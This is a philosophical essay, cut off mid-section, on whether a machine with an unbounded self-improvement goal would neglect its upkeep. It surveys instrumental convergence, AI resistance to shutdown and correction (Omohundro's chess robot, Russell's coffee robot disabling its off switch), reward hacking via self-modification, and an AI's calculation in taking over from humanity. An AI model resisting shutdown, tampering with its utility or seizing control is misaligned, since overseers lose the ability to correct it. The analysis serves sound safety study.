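# Would a machine driven to improve itself without limit neglect its own survival and upkeep?

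## The argument and its premises

A self-improving machine is a computer system that changes its own software or hardware to become more capable. Suppose one runs on a battery in an empty building. It tests a faster version of its planning code, installs it and starts on the next version. It does not go to the charger when the battery is at eleven per cent, or close the connection when an intruder copies its files over the network, because either task would take time away from the code. By evening the battery is flat, so the rewriting stops.

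Most theorists of artificial agents expect a capable machine to behave quite differently. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, is the best-known of them: Omohundro (2007) listed self-preservation among the drives that self-improvement produces in a system. The argument for the opposite view is short:

1. The machine's only final goal is to get better.
2. That goal has no upper limit and no conditions attached.
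3. Effort, computation and energy are limited, so what goes to upkeep does not go to improvement.
4. Nothing else in the machine gives weight to threats or to upkeep.

Conclusion: the machine neglects threats and upkeep.

Upkeep means what a machine needs to keep running: energy, repair, storage, backups, security and routine checks. Self-preservation is broader and means acting to avoid one's own destruction, shutdown or disabling damage.

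This argument is reconstructed from remarks in papers, talks and forum threads. No single author has made it in this form, and several of the people who made those remarks were arguing for a different conclusion. Alexey Turchin, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, has described a similar idea. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, modelled self-improvement as happening on several levels, from hardware up to the goal system. Another version of the draft, *Levels of AI Self-Improvement*, describes an "optimization trap", in which the expected benefit of optimisation is so large that the system ignores every other useful activity. The system never returns to its original problem, because it either strives for capability without end or destroys itself. Unlike the machine in the present argument, this one began improving in order to solve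 some other problem, and the passage mentions neither threats nor upkeep.

### Goals, expected values and the future

A final goal is something a system values for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave some deliberately odd examples, including a machine whose sole aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with something else it values. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a robot that dodges a truck because it could not fetch coffee if it were crushed.

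An AI doesn't need an inner life to be described as having "reasons", "fears" and "goals". Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, says readers can treat these words as metaphors, since a system that takes complex courses of action to maximise an objective will act as if it had reasons, fears and goals.

A machine that maximises expected value multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the option with the highest total. A rewrite with a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 units of capability and a 10 per cent chance of gaining nothing has an expected value of 9, so the machine prefers it to a certain gain of 8. The values come from a utility function, which Omohundro (2009) explained in *AGI-08 Talk* as a weighting that gives each outcome a real number for how desirable it is.

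Results also arrive at different times. In Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) an agent chooses the actions that maximise the expected sum of its discounted future utility. Written out, the agent maximises

E[u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + … + γᴴu_H],

where E stands for the expected value, uₜ is the utility gained t steps from now, H is the horizon and γ (gamma) is the discount factor.

The horizon is how far into the future the system counts results when it chooses. Suppose a machine gains one unit per hour of work, can work for ten hours on a full charge, and takes one hour to recharge fully. Over a ten-hour horizon, it gains ten units if it never recharges and nine if it does. Over twenty hours, it gains ten units without recharging and nineteen with it. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1, and the system multiplies a result by it once for each step into the future.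 With a factor of 0.9 per hour, a unit gained ten hours from now counts for about 0.35 of a unit gained now; with a factor of 0.5, it counts for about a thousandth.

### How much each premise carries

Premise 1 describes an unusual machine. Call its aim an improvement goal: a final goal of becoming more capable, as distinct from improving in order to do some other task. In the standard accounts of AI risk, as Salib summarises them, self-improvement is a means, attractive because better capabilities help with essentially any goal. Still, nothing rules an improvement goal out in principle. Bostrom holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, though he adds that this is a claim about logical possibility and that building a given goal into a machine may be hard. People could also supply the goal directly. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement* mentions reckless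 owners who instruct a system to become a superintelligence. (An instruction like that gives the machine a target, so it meets premise 1 more plainly than premise 2.)

In Premise 2, "no upper limit" means that the objective is unbounded. Its value can always rise further, so the machine never reaches a point where it has improved enough and has effort to spare. "No conditions" means that the goal has no added requirements, such as "keep the battery above twenty per cent". The sort of process people have in mind is recursive self-improvement, which Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defined in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) as getting better at getting better. In theory, this process escapes diminishing returns and goes on without end.

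The same paper argues that the speed of light, quantum noise and the supply of matter all limit computation. Some tasks also leave no room for improvement beyond a certain point. Once a program plays perfect checkers, a more intelligent program can't play better. I don't think these limits refute premise 2, because whether an objective is unbounded depends on how the machine ranks outcomes. A machine at the limits of physics would still rank a slightly better version of itself above the present one, and its goal would still contain no stopping point.

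Premise 3 is the least controversial. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, an AI has finite time, space, matter, energy and computing power at any moment. Under the resource balance principle, which Omohundro (2013) named in *Rational agents have universal drives*, a rational system moves resources towards whichever part of itself adds most to expected utility, and stops when one more unit would add the same everywhere. If the machine has a hundred units of computing time and a unit spent on backups adds nothing to its goal, all hundred go to the code. The principle does not settle whether backups really add nothing, which is left to premise 4.

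Premise 4 rests on the idea that a goal gives no weight to what it leaves out. Omohundro's example is a chess robot whose utility function rewards only won games. Nothing in that function counts against murder, so the robot would kill a person who kept trying to unplug it. The function does not mention unplugging either, but Omohundro expects the robot to resist it because an unplugged robot wins no games. A machine may therefore still give weight to something its final goal leaves out, as a means to that goal.

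Premise 4 can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, it means only that the machine has no second final goal, such as staying alive. The conclusion does not follow from that, since the improvement goal might itself give the machine a reason to recharge. On the broad reading, it also means that the machine gives upkeep no weight as a means to improvement. The conclusion then follows, but almost entirely from this premise, and a defender has to describe a machine of which the premise is true. It would be true of a machine that plans only a very short way ahead, steeply discounts future improvement, or has a model of the world that leaves out its battery.

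### Threats, upkeep and the job itself

The word "neglect" covers three failures that can occur separately. One is neglect of threats, where the machine fails to respond to something that may destroy it, disable it or take it over, such as an intruder, a fire or an operator about to switch it off. Some threats come from the improvement itself. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement* points out that a program can crash if it alters the lines it is executing. A careful machine would therefore edit a copy and restart.

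Neglecting upkeep is more certain to disable a machine than ignoring threats, because a threat may never materialise but a battery always runs flat if it isn't recharged. Some routine upkeep also guards against rare threats. For example, Omohundro expects self-protecting systems to store their data redundantly, spread it over several locations and defend it against intrusion, all of which uses resources even when nothing goes wrong.

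In his talk, Omohundro recalled that rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains refused food and sex and pressed a button all the time. This is good evidence that one strong drive can stop an animal from eating. It is weaker evidence about a machine that plans, because nothing in the story suggests that the rats considered whether eating would let them press the button more times.

A machine neglects its job when it fails to do the work its builders wanted. A railway scheduling system might constantly improve its own planning code, charge itself, patch its software and repel every intruder, yet never produce a timetable. The optimization trap is a failure of this kind. A reason to survive gives the system a reason to schedule trains only if it expects its owners to switch it off for idleness.

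### Neglect by choice and neglect by blindness

A machine neglects a danger by choice when its model of the world includes the danger but its calculation still favours carrying on. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement* gives a rule for a risk-neutral AI trying to take over from humanity: it forgoes extensive self-improvement if its chance of success without improving exceeds its chance of surviving improvement multiplied by its chance of success once improved. In an invented example, a machine has a 50 per cent chance of success as it is, a 90 per cent chance once improved, and a 60 per cent chance of surviving improvement. Improving raises its overall chance of success to 54 per cent, so it goes ahead despite a 40 per cent chance of destroying itself.

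A machine that values only improvement gains nothing by staying as it is. Its choice is therefore between fast, risky improvement and slow, safe improvement, and which it prefers depends on how far ahead it plans and how much it discounts future gains.

A machine could also neglect its survival through blindness, never weighing a danger because it never represents it. The clearest remarks on this are in *No Basic AI Drives*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, where one side maintains that an artificial agent has no concern about dying unless someone defines that concern in detail. A person has some idea of whether an agent dies when it stops computing or moves to other hardware, but a program has none until its designers or its training supply one. On this view, an agent with the goal of reaching Africa might as well wait for continental drift.

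The people replying in the thread assume a different agent. One argues that an agent with an endless horizon and almost no discounting would probably start its move to Africa by building a defence system against meteorites. Another considers an agent that gets 100 units of utility for being in Africa and faces a 0.00001 per cent chance of destruction each year. Waiting a year lowers its expected utility by about 0.00001 units, a tiny loss, but enough to make a strict maximiser leave now. The sceptics answer that this holds for a full maximiser with a detailed model of itself, but they doubt that people will build one before something cruder. Both sides can be right because they are describing different machines.

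A machine may neglect its upkeep because it fails to see the need or because it chooses to. The two may look identical from outside, since the battery runs flat either way. Bostrom expects an agent to recognise more of its instrumental reasons as its intelligence grows, so failing to see the need should become rarer in more capable machines. Neglect by choice need not become rarer, because a better model of the world only makes the machine's gamble better informed. A machine whose planning horizon ends before its battery runs out also neglects its upkeep by choice, since it can predict the flat battery and still give it no weight.

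### Where the replies strike

The usual reply, that a machine must survive in order to improve, challenges the broad reading of premise 4. It also casts doubt on premise 3, because the trade-off between upkeep and improvement holds for any single hour but may not hold over a longer period. A dispute about what "better" covers challenges premise 1 as the argument uses it, since the machine's goal already includes upkeep if being better includes being durable. Bounded objectives remove the words "no upper limit" from premise 2. Explicit resource tradeoffs leave resources scarce but challenge premises 2 and 4 together, by building a penalty for neglect into what the machine maximises. The record of existing AI systems is relevant first to premise 1, because a system that skips its backups while pursuing some other task neglects upkeep without having an improvement goal.

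## What would be improved, and what would be preserved

A laptop with a flat battery still has the same processor, memory and files, so whether it has become a worse computer depends on what "better" means. How much upkeep a goal of self-improvement already includes also depends on that meaning, and people who discuss self-improving machines use "better" in at least four ways.

### Four meanings of "better"

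Most often, a "better" machine means one that is more able to reach some other goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses this sense when it derives a drive to self-improvement from goal-seeking. A railway scheduler with a flat battery is worse in this sense because it can't produce timetables, so keeping it good includes charging it. This holds only while the railway needs timetables. If the line closes on Friday, a flat battery on Saturday doesn't matter to the goal. Strictly speaking, the scheduler has no improvement goal, because its goal is to produce timetables. A true improvement goal of this kind would be to become able to reach as many goals as possible, whether or not the machine ever pursues any of them. That goal also includes upkeep, because a machine that can't start can't reach any goals.

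"Better" can also mean a higher score on a proxy measure, which stands in for what is actually wanted. Suppose the score is a mark in a programming exam and the machine has ten days. It could overclock its processors, score 90 on the first day and burn out, or it could run within its limits and score 80 every day. If only the best mark counts, burning out wins by 90 to 80. If the score is the average over ten days, with a zero for every missed day, burning out loses by 9 to 80, because the average, unlike the best mark, penalizes breaking down. A score can also rise without any improvement, as with the game-playing AIs in Salib that crashed the game when they were about to lose.

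A machine might instead count itself better when it knows more. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, write a goal of this sort, adapted from the work of Laurent Orseau, as

u(h) = 1 − ρ(h),

where h is the history of everything the agent has done and observed, and ρ(h) is the probability that the agent's beliefs gave to that history. Observations that the agent could not predict push ρ down and the utility up. After two tosses of a fair coin the utility is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and after three it is 0.875. Suppose the sensors then fail in a way the agent foresaw and deliver only blanks. The probability hardly changes, so the utility stays near 0.875. By this formula the broken machine is no worse than it was before it broke. It only misses the 0.94 or so that a fourth toss would have brought. Other wordings give other answers.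 If only what the machine can still recall counts as knowledge, a fire in its memory bank destroys past gains as well as future ones. If findings stored anywhere count, the machine could post its results to an archive and burn.

In the plainest sense, self-improvement means increasing raw capacity, such as speed or memory. A flat battery doesn't lower a machine's rated speed, and an intruder who copies its files doesn't reduce its memory, but a burnt-out memory chip does. A machine with this goal would therefore have a direct reason to repair itself, but none to recharge or guard its secrets. If the goal is instead the speed the machine actually delivers each hour, a flat battery reduces that to zero, so the machine would also have a direct reason to recharge.

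An improvement goal may therefore require nearly all of a machine's upkeep or very little of it, and a designer could easily determine which by accident. The argument that the machine would neglect its upkeep works only if its goal is something like the best score ever achieved or the highest rated speed. If the goal is average performance over time, or the speed actually delivered, the machine must stay in working order to achieve it, at least until the end of the period the goal covers.

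### Improvement for its own sake

None of this settles whether anything would want improvement as a final goal. The common view is that improvement always serves some other goal, but the British philosopher Nick Land holds nearly the reverse. He argues against the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, the blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes the central line of Land's reply: "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes." By these drives Land means self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity, which most people regard as means. He draws his evidence from natural history, where animals ate because eating helped them reproduce and came to want food for itself. Land thinks every final goal in nature began as a means in this way, and that intelligence is the most powerful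 means.

Pollack finds the claim about evolution plausible but denies that Land can know there are no purposes outside nature. He adds that if nature sets no higher purpose, people are free to choose their own goals, and he would rather choose the health and happiness of human societies. This is a fair reply, because even if all values began as means to something else, it does not follow that anyone must adopt intelligence as the goal.

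Land's other argument starts from an older thought experiment, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he can foresee the murders. Land instead offers Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't predict without taking it. Land calls wanting this pill the "will-to-think". He argues that refusing it means ranking some value above thinking, and that nobody can defend that ranking without relying on thought. The last step is weak, since a person can rely on a map to choose a house without valuing maps above houses. Gandhi can likewise use the intelligence he has to decide that the pill is too great a risk to what he cares about.

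Jessica Taylor, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, partly agrees with Land in *Book Review*, her essay on his collection *Xenosystems*. She thinks Land's idea of the will-to-think refutes the less technical versions of orthogonality, which assume that intelligence should serve the values people already have. The technical version is harder to refute. Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as theoretical designs such as AIXI (Marcus Hutter's uncomputable model of an ideal learning agent) and as physically possible machines.

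*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a more careful restatement of Land's position, concedes that a brilliant machine devoted to paper clips is possible. It argues only that, among machines that compete and rewrite themselves, such a machine would tend to lose to those that value intelligence directly. As the paper clip machine learns more, its concepts of the world change, and it has to keep working out what "paper clip" means in terms of its latest physics. A machine that values intelligence directly doesn't have to do this extra work.

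The standard answer is that the paper-clip machine can do science and hoard computing power "for now", and so behave just like its rival until the competition is over. It might also win once and then lock everyone else out. The essay responds that holding on to such a victory would require endless intelligence. A commenter on the essay also objected that ants thrive without being clever, and that swarms of simple, fast-mutating programs might beat a few brilliant ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future. The essay lists findings that would count against it, such as narrow-minded agents regularly beating intelligence-seekers in complex environments, but it offers no experiment, so the size of the translation cost is a guess.

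Whether the machine would neglect its upkeep depends less on this dispute than it seems to. Bostrom's view already allows improvement as a final goal. Land's view makes such a goal likely, but he also lists self-preservation alongside intelligence as a real purpose, and selection quickly removes machines that let their batteries run flat. So anyone who accepts premise 1 because of Land should expect the machine to look after itself.

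### Which self has to survive

Self-preservation also depends on what counts as the "self". For software, it could be the code, the goals, the line of successors that the machine builds, or the running process, which exists only while the program executes. Ordinary events can end one of these while leaving another intact.

| Event | Running process | Code | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart after a power cut | ends | survives | survive |
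| Rewrite of the planning code | may continue | changes | survive if the rewrite leaves them alone |
| Retraining that shifts what the system values | may continue | changes | change |
| Self-deletion after building a successor with the same goals | ends | ends | survive in the successor |

A machine that valued its running process could never install an update that required a restart. One that valued its exact code could not improve its software at all. A goal of self-improvement therefore fits badly with either kind of self-preservation, and fits better with preserving goals or a line of successors. Salib likewise sets aside puzzles about identity and asks only whether the improved system would share the goals the original holds when it has to decide whether to improve.

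Suppose a machine builds a better version of itself, starts it and then deletes itself. If its goal is for the most capable system in existence to become even more capable, it may have succeeded completely. If its goal is to become more capable itself, success depends on whether "itself" includes the successor. If "itself" means one particular installation, the deletion would defeat the goal. Salib expects that goals will usually refer to the machine itself, because training normally has to reward a system for its own actions. For example, a program that earned a point whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip would learn little about making them.

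Even with the impersonal goal, the machine can delete itself too soon. Suppose the original gains 10 units of capability a day and the successor gains 15, or 16 once the original's storage is free. The successor has a 5 per cent chance of failing on its first day and gaining nothing. Over a hundred days, deleting the original at once has an expected value of 0.95 × 1,600 = 1,520 units. Waiting one day loses one unit if the successor works. If it fails, the original can resume work and gain 990 units over the remaining days, so the expected value of waiting is about 1,569 units. A machine that deletes itself without waiting has neglected a threat, although it would have been right to delete itself a day later.

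When a machine passes its goal to a successor, it also passes on the work of upkeep. If it checks the successor and hands over the charger before it disappears, it hasn't neglected anything. Salib allows that a creator might gladly accept replacement if the new system were perfectly aligned with the creator's highest priorities.

### How an agent values its future self

Whether a machine passes its goals on intact depends on how it evaluates its own future. Everitt, Filan and their colleagues at the Australian National University studied this with a model in which an agent makes two choices at every step. It picks an ordinary action and either the policy (the rule for choosing actions) or the utility function it will have at the next step. It can choose any rewrite at any time. They use the term "self-modification" broadly, and their examples include a robot that plugs itself into a terminal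 to patch its code and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. By that standard, a machine that lets its circuits overheat is also modifying itself.

Like Hibbard's agent, this one maximises its expected discounted utility, but it has no horizon, and the utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. This doesn't specify whether the agent judges the future by its present utility function or by the one it will have by then. It also doesn't specify whether the agent expects its present policy to keep choosing its actions or takes account of the policy it will actually have. Everitt and colleagues define three types of value function that differ on these two points.

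A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that time. It does best by switching to a function that gives every situation a 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, scoring 0.6 at every step without switching is worth 6 in total, while switching is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy can beat it. They describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface, uses it to set its own utility to 1 forever, and no longer needs to win. A hedonistic improver would likewise redefine "more capable" so that everything qualified, and then stop improving. It is less certain what the agent would do next. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, so it may do nothing except upkeep. In a milder case, it doesn't mind if someone shuts it down. Everitt and colleagues leave open what determines which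 case occurs.

An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, even if it rewrites itself. Such an agent provably gives an action the same value whichever rewrite comes with it. Suppose one rewrite disconnects the battery gauge from the planner. The agent predicts that its present, healthy planner will still be in charge tomorrow, so it expects no harm from the rewrite and may accept or reject it. If it accepts, it neglects its upkeep because it fails to foresee the damage. More knowledge may not fix this, because an agent's model of the world can include self-modification while its value function doesn't use that part of the model.

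A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what its rewritten self would actually do. If the chess program were realistic, it would predict that a version of itself that counted any position as good enough would win fewer games, so it would leave its utility function alone. The main theorem shows that if such an agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts is also optimal according to its original utility function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function.

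"Harmless" here means harmless to the original goal. If that goal is the best exam mark ever achieved, a rewrite that scores 90 and melts the processors may be optimal, in which case a realistic agent will choose it. Under the theorem, the agent keeps pursuing its original goal, but whether the machine survives depends on what that goal is. Everitt and colleagues also point out that a realistic agent resists designers who try to correct a badly written goal, and that it may remove its own tendency to explore, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. The theorem doesn't rule out an agent feeding itself false observations, using what is known as a delusion box. It also assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite will do.

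### Salib's reason for declining an upgrade

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks that most AIs able to improve themselves would lack this knowledge and would therefore decline to improve themselves. He argues that a more capable AI might threaten the AI that built it for the same standard reasons it might threaten humans. For example, a paper-clip machine might build a more powerful system to collect steel, and the new system might soon begin to dismantle the hardware that the paper-clip machine runs on.

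Copying the goal doesn't remove the danger. If the original earns credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, and the new system has a copy of that rule, the original has built a stronger competitor for the same steel. The original could instead give both systems one shared objective, or retrain itself so that no separate rival exists. Salib replies that a trained system may not value the objective it was trained on. An AI rewarded for making paper clips might have come to value bending wire. A better version might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. It would make paper clips more efficiently, but the original would lose what it cares about, which is bending wire.

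In an experiment that Salib cites, researchers trained an AI to open locked chests with keys and rewarded it only for opening chests. The training levels always held more chests than keys. In later levels with twice as many keys as chests, the AI collected every key before it opened the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. The experiment supports his claim that learned goals can drift from rewarded ones. It involved no self-improvement, so it can't show that an AI would notice this drift and refrain from improving itself.

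For that step Salib relies on the order in which three abilities appear: improving oneself, recognising the risk, and making sure that an improved system shares one's goals. Recognising the risk looks easiest, because an AI that can do advanced machine-learning research presumably already understands that it is an AI and that a stronger system could have other aims. Aligning the improved system looks hardest. Salib therefore expects AIs to see the danger before they can align a stronger system, and he predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level if the choice is left to them. The order isn't certain, because a machine might improve itself by trial and error, testing thousands of changes and keeping whatever works, without understanding much about itself or the risk.

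The strongest reply is that many upgrades don't change a machine's goals. A machine can run on more processors, add memory, use a better search tool or prove that a faster algorithm gives the same answers as the old one. Salib grants that faster hardware is a limited and fairly low-risk improvement, but objects that an AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would notice, and that a very large increase in speed could change how a system behaves. A machine that rents another thousand processors, however, needs no factory. Copies of the machine are riskier because each may value only its own output, although copies that delete themselves after an hour's work have little time to become rivals. Backups help less than they might seem to, because a machine whose goals have changed has a reason to protect the new ones, and something else would have to decide whether to restore the old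 version. Salib's argument is strongest for deep retraining and weak for added hardware, which could improve a machine a great deal by itself.

Salib's examples are machines that want something other than improvement. The threat he describes holds for an improver whose goal refers to the improver itself, but much of it disappears if the goal is impersonal, because a rival with odd values is still a more capable system. But the improver would still care what its successor did next. By Salib's reasoning, a successor that loves casting would refuse to improve for fear of its own successor, so the improver has good reason to pass on its goal as well as its abilities. It also can't refuse every risky upgrade forever without giving up the only thing it wants. Salib's cautious machine gives up improvement to survive, which is the opposite of the neglect in question.

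### Whether a rational machine must keep its goal

Salib and Everitt's group both assume that an agent has reason to protect its present goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires this. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Predictions about advanced AI usually assume only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that drops a goal does not fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because it pursues the goal until the change and no longer has it afterwards.

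In an example from Southan and colleagues, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she drops the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Southan and colleagues hold that she has not failed at any of her goals, because by Tuesday she no longer had this one.

Critics in the LessWrong thread on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argue that an agent that lets itself lose a goal makes its mistake while it still has the goal. One of them discusses Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to keep it. If she doesn't press it, she knowingly passes up something she needs to get the wall painted, at a time when she still wants it painted. On this view, her decision is irrational even though she feels no loss on the second day.

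Others think the argument describes an agent that looks only one step ahead. Suppose two actions each make ten paper clips now, but one also changes the agent's goal from paper clips to cakes. An agent that counts only the present step has no reason to prefer either action, while one that counts paper clips over its whole future, because they are its present goal, avoids the change. A critic also compared the argument's agent to the hedonistic agents of Everitt and colleagues, which judge each moment by the goal they have at that moment and so would want to adopt very easy goals. Southan rejected both comparisons. He wrote that keeping a goal is usually rational and that the paper does not predict that AIs will change their goals. He claims only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational. He also conceded that timing was no longer the real issue and that the name had survived from an earlier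 draft.

The remaining disagreement is about what it is to have a goal. If having a goal includes caring now about whether it comes true later, Marian has a reason to press the button and the critics are right. If a goal is only an end that an agent intends to bring about for as long as it has that intention, Southan and colleagues have a case. Everitt's realistic agent has a goal in the caring sense by definition, so Southan and colleagues' argument does not affect the theorem. Predicting behaviour may require only a weaker claim than either side makes. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to show that even when an agent's basic desires are chosen at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards keeping them.

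The timing argument doesn't excuse a machine that lets its battery die, even though a dead machine has no goal left to fail at. Southan and colleagues accept that an agent normally acts irrationally if it ensures now that it will later lack the means to its goal. They make an exception only "when the means in question is the goal itself", which doesn't cover electricity. By both their standard and their critics', a machine that wants to be more capable next week makes a mistake if it lets its battery run flat today.

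## Why a machine that wants to improve has a reason to survive

A machine can't keep improving once it is destroyed, so a machine that wants only to become more capable has a reason to charge its battery and keep intruders out, even if it places no value on its own existence. This is the main reply to premise 4 on its broad reading, that the machine gives upkeep no weight even as a means. The reply applies a more general argument that Omohundro worked out for his chess robot.

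### From chess to self-protection

Omohundro (2008) expected that, without special precautions, the robot would resist unplugging, copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. In a talk on the paper that March, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and whether its builders used neural networks or theorem provers. A sufficiently powerful system can also change its own software or hardware. These changes matter more than most actions because they last. A faster algorithm, for example, speeds up everything the system does with it afterwards. A botched change lasts too, so the system will study itself and deliberate before it alters anything, and it will spell out its goals so that later versions keep serving them.

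The system also has to resolve conflicts among its own preferences. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to look for such conflicts and remove them if the repair doesn't take too many resources. In the limit, it will choose as an agent that maximises expected utility would. The chess robot will then protect itself to prevent futures in which it plays no more chess, because it gives those futures a very low value.

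In this account, chess is the goal and improvement is a means. The last step also works when improvement is the goal, because it requires only a goal that the machine advances by running. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) summarized the argument by saying that a machine whose goal is good chess, and which plays no chess when it is off, should try to stay on. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this to friends, while members of his lecture audiences had stood up and shouted at him. But the argument depends on the condition that the machine plays no chess when off. A machine whose goal is the highest exam mark it ever achieves, for example, keeps its best mark after it burns out and loses only the chance of a better one.

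Omohundro calls self-protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. He points out that people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it. For a machine whose only goal is to improve itself, recharging is likewise a means to an end.

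### Bostrom's condition and Russell's coffee

Bostrom developed the argument into his instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

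His case for self-preservation applies to agents whose final goal extends some way into the future. Such an agent can often make its goal more likely by acting later, which gives it a reason now to stay around. He concludes only that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, agents that don't value survival for its own sake would still value it "to some degree" as a means.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has the best-known version of this argument. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he considers a robot whose sole instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot would wish to go on existing because it can't carry out its purpose if it is dead, even though this wish is neither innate nor put in by its builders. Russell (2017) put this on a workshop slide as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". His later slides infer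 that because the robot must fetch the coffee and can't do so if it is dead, it must disable its off switch.

As written, the inference relies on two unstated assumptions, that someone might press the switch before the coffee arrives and that disabling the switch is worth the trouble. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a more exact version, which Russell gave in an argument with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who had told readers not to fear the Terminator. Russell described a small Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses actions and chance helps determine the results. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human in the model has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent can press a button that switches off the human. In a passage quoted in *Fetch The Coffee!*, Russell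 says the optimal agent presses the button, though it has no survival instinct and hates no one.

That is true for every probability, however small, only if pressing the button doesn't reduce the reward. If pressing it takes a minute and the reward shrinks as the coffee cools, preventing a small enough risk of interruption isn't worth the minute. Upkeep always takes some time or resources, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much it takes and how much it improves the machine's chance of survival.

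The coffee robot's reason to survive also ends once it has delivered the coffee, because it has nothing left to do. A machine with an unbounded improvement goal always has more to do. Premise 2 therefore gives a patient machine a permanent reason to survive, although it was supposed to make neglect more likely.

### A machine with ten units of effort

Suppose a machine has 10 units of effort a day, and each unit it spends on improvement gains one point of capability. It can instead spend 2 or 4 of those units on upkeep. At the end of each day it may fail for good, although the points it has gained still count. Without upkeep, the chance of failure is 10 per cent a day. Spending 2 units on charging, backups and basic security cuts that to 1 per cent. Spending 2 more on precautions against rare faults cuts it only to 0.9 per cent.

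If the machine gains g points a day and fails with probability p at the end of each day, it works for 1/p days on average. Its expected lifetime gain is therefore g/p.

| Units on upkeep | Points a day | Daily chance of failure | Average working life | Expected lifetime gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% | 10 days | 100 points |
| 2 | 8 | 1% | 100 days | 800 points |
| 4 | 6 | 0.9% | 111 days | about 667 points |

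A patient improver chooses two units of upkeep. This reduces its improvement by two points every day, but it ends up with eight times as much improvement as it would have without upkeep. Premise 3 holds for any single day, but over a lifetime, upkeep makes most of the improvement possible.

The machine also stops at two units. Four would let it survive eleven days longer on average, and a machine that valued survival for its own sake would use four. The improver doesn't, because each day would then yield only six points. It has a reason to add safety only when the longer survival is worth the improvement it gives up each day, and the best amount depends on how quickly each extra unit lowers the risk.

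### Shorter horizons and steeper discounts

These totals count every future day in full. A machine that counts only the next N days expects to gain

g × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] / p

points, if it picks one level of upkeep and keeps to it.

| Horizon | No upkeep | Two units of upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 8 |
| 6 days | 46.86 | 46.82 |
| 7 days | 52.17 | 54.35 |
| 30 days | 95.76 | 208.24 |

The machine has the same goal in both rows, but neglecting upkeep scores 0.04 points higher over six days, while doing upkeep scores more than two points higher over seven.

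A machine that can choose its upkeep anew each morning does better than either column. Two units of upkeep take two points off today's gain and cut the chance of losing everything after today by nine percentage points. That is worthwhile when the machine expects more than 2/0.09, or about 22, points from later days. With three days left, counting today, it expects only 19 points from the other two, so it skips the upkeep. With four days left, it expects about 27 from the other three, so it does the upkeep. Given exactly a week, the machine would maintain itself for four days and then stop, for an expected gain of 57.56 points.

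Stopping upkeep near a real deadline does little harm, but a planning horizon that moves forward each day can do far more. Suppose a machine makes a new plan every morning, always looking three days ahead, counting today. It always plans as if it had three days left, so it never does any upkeep and gains 100 points on average before it fails. A machine that looks four days ahead does its upkeep every day and gains 800, because the extra day is enough to make the small amount of upkeep worthwhile.

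Discounting has a similar effect. With a discount factor of γ a day and no fixed horizon, the expected gain becomes

g / [1 − γ(1 − p)].

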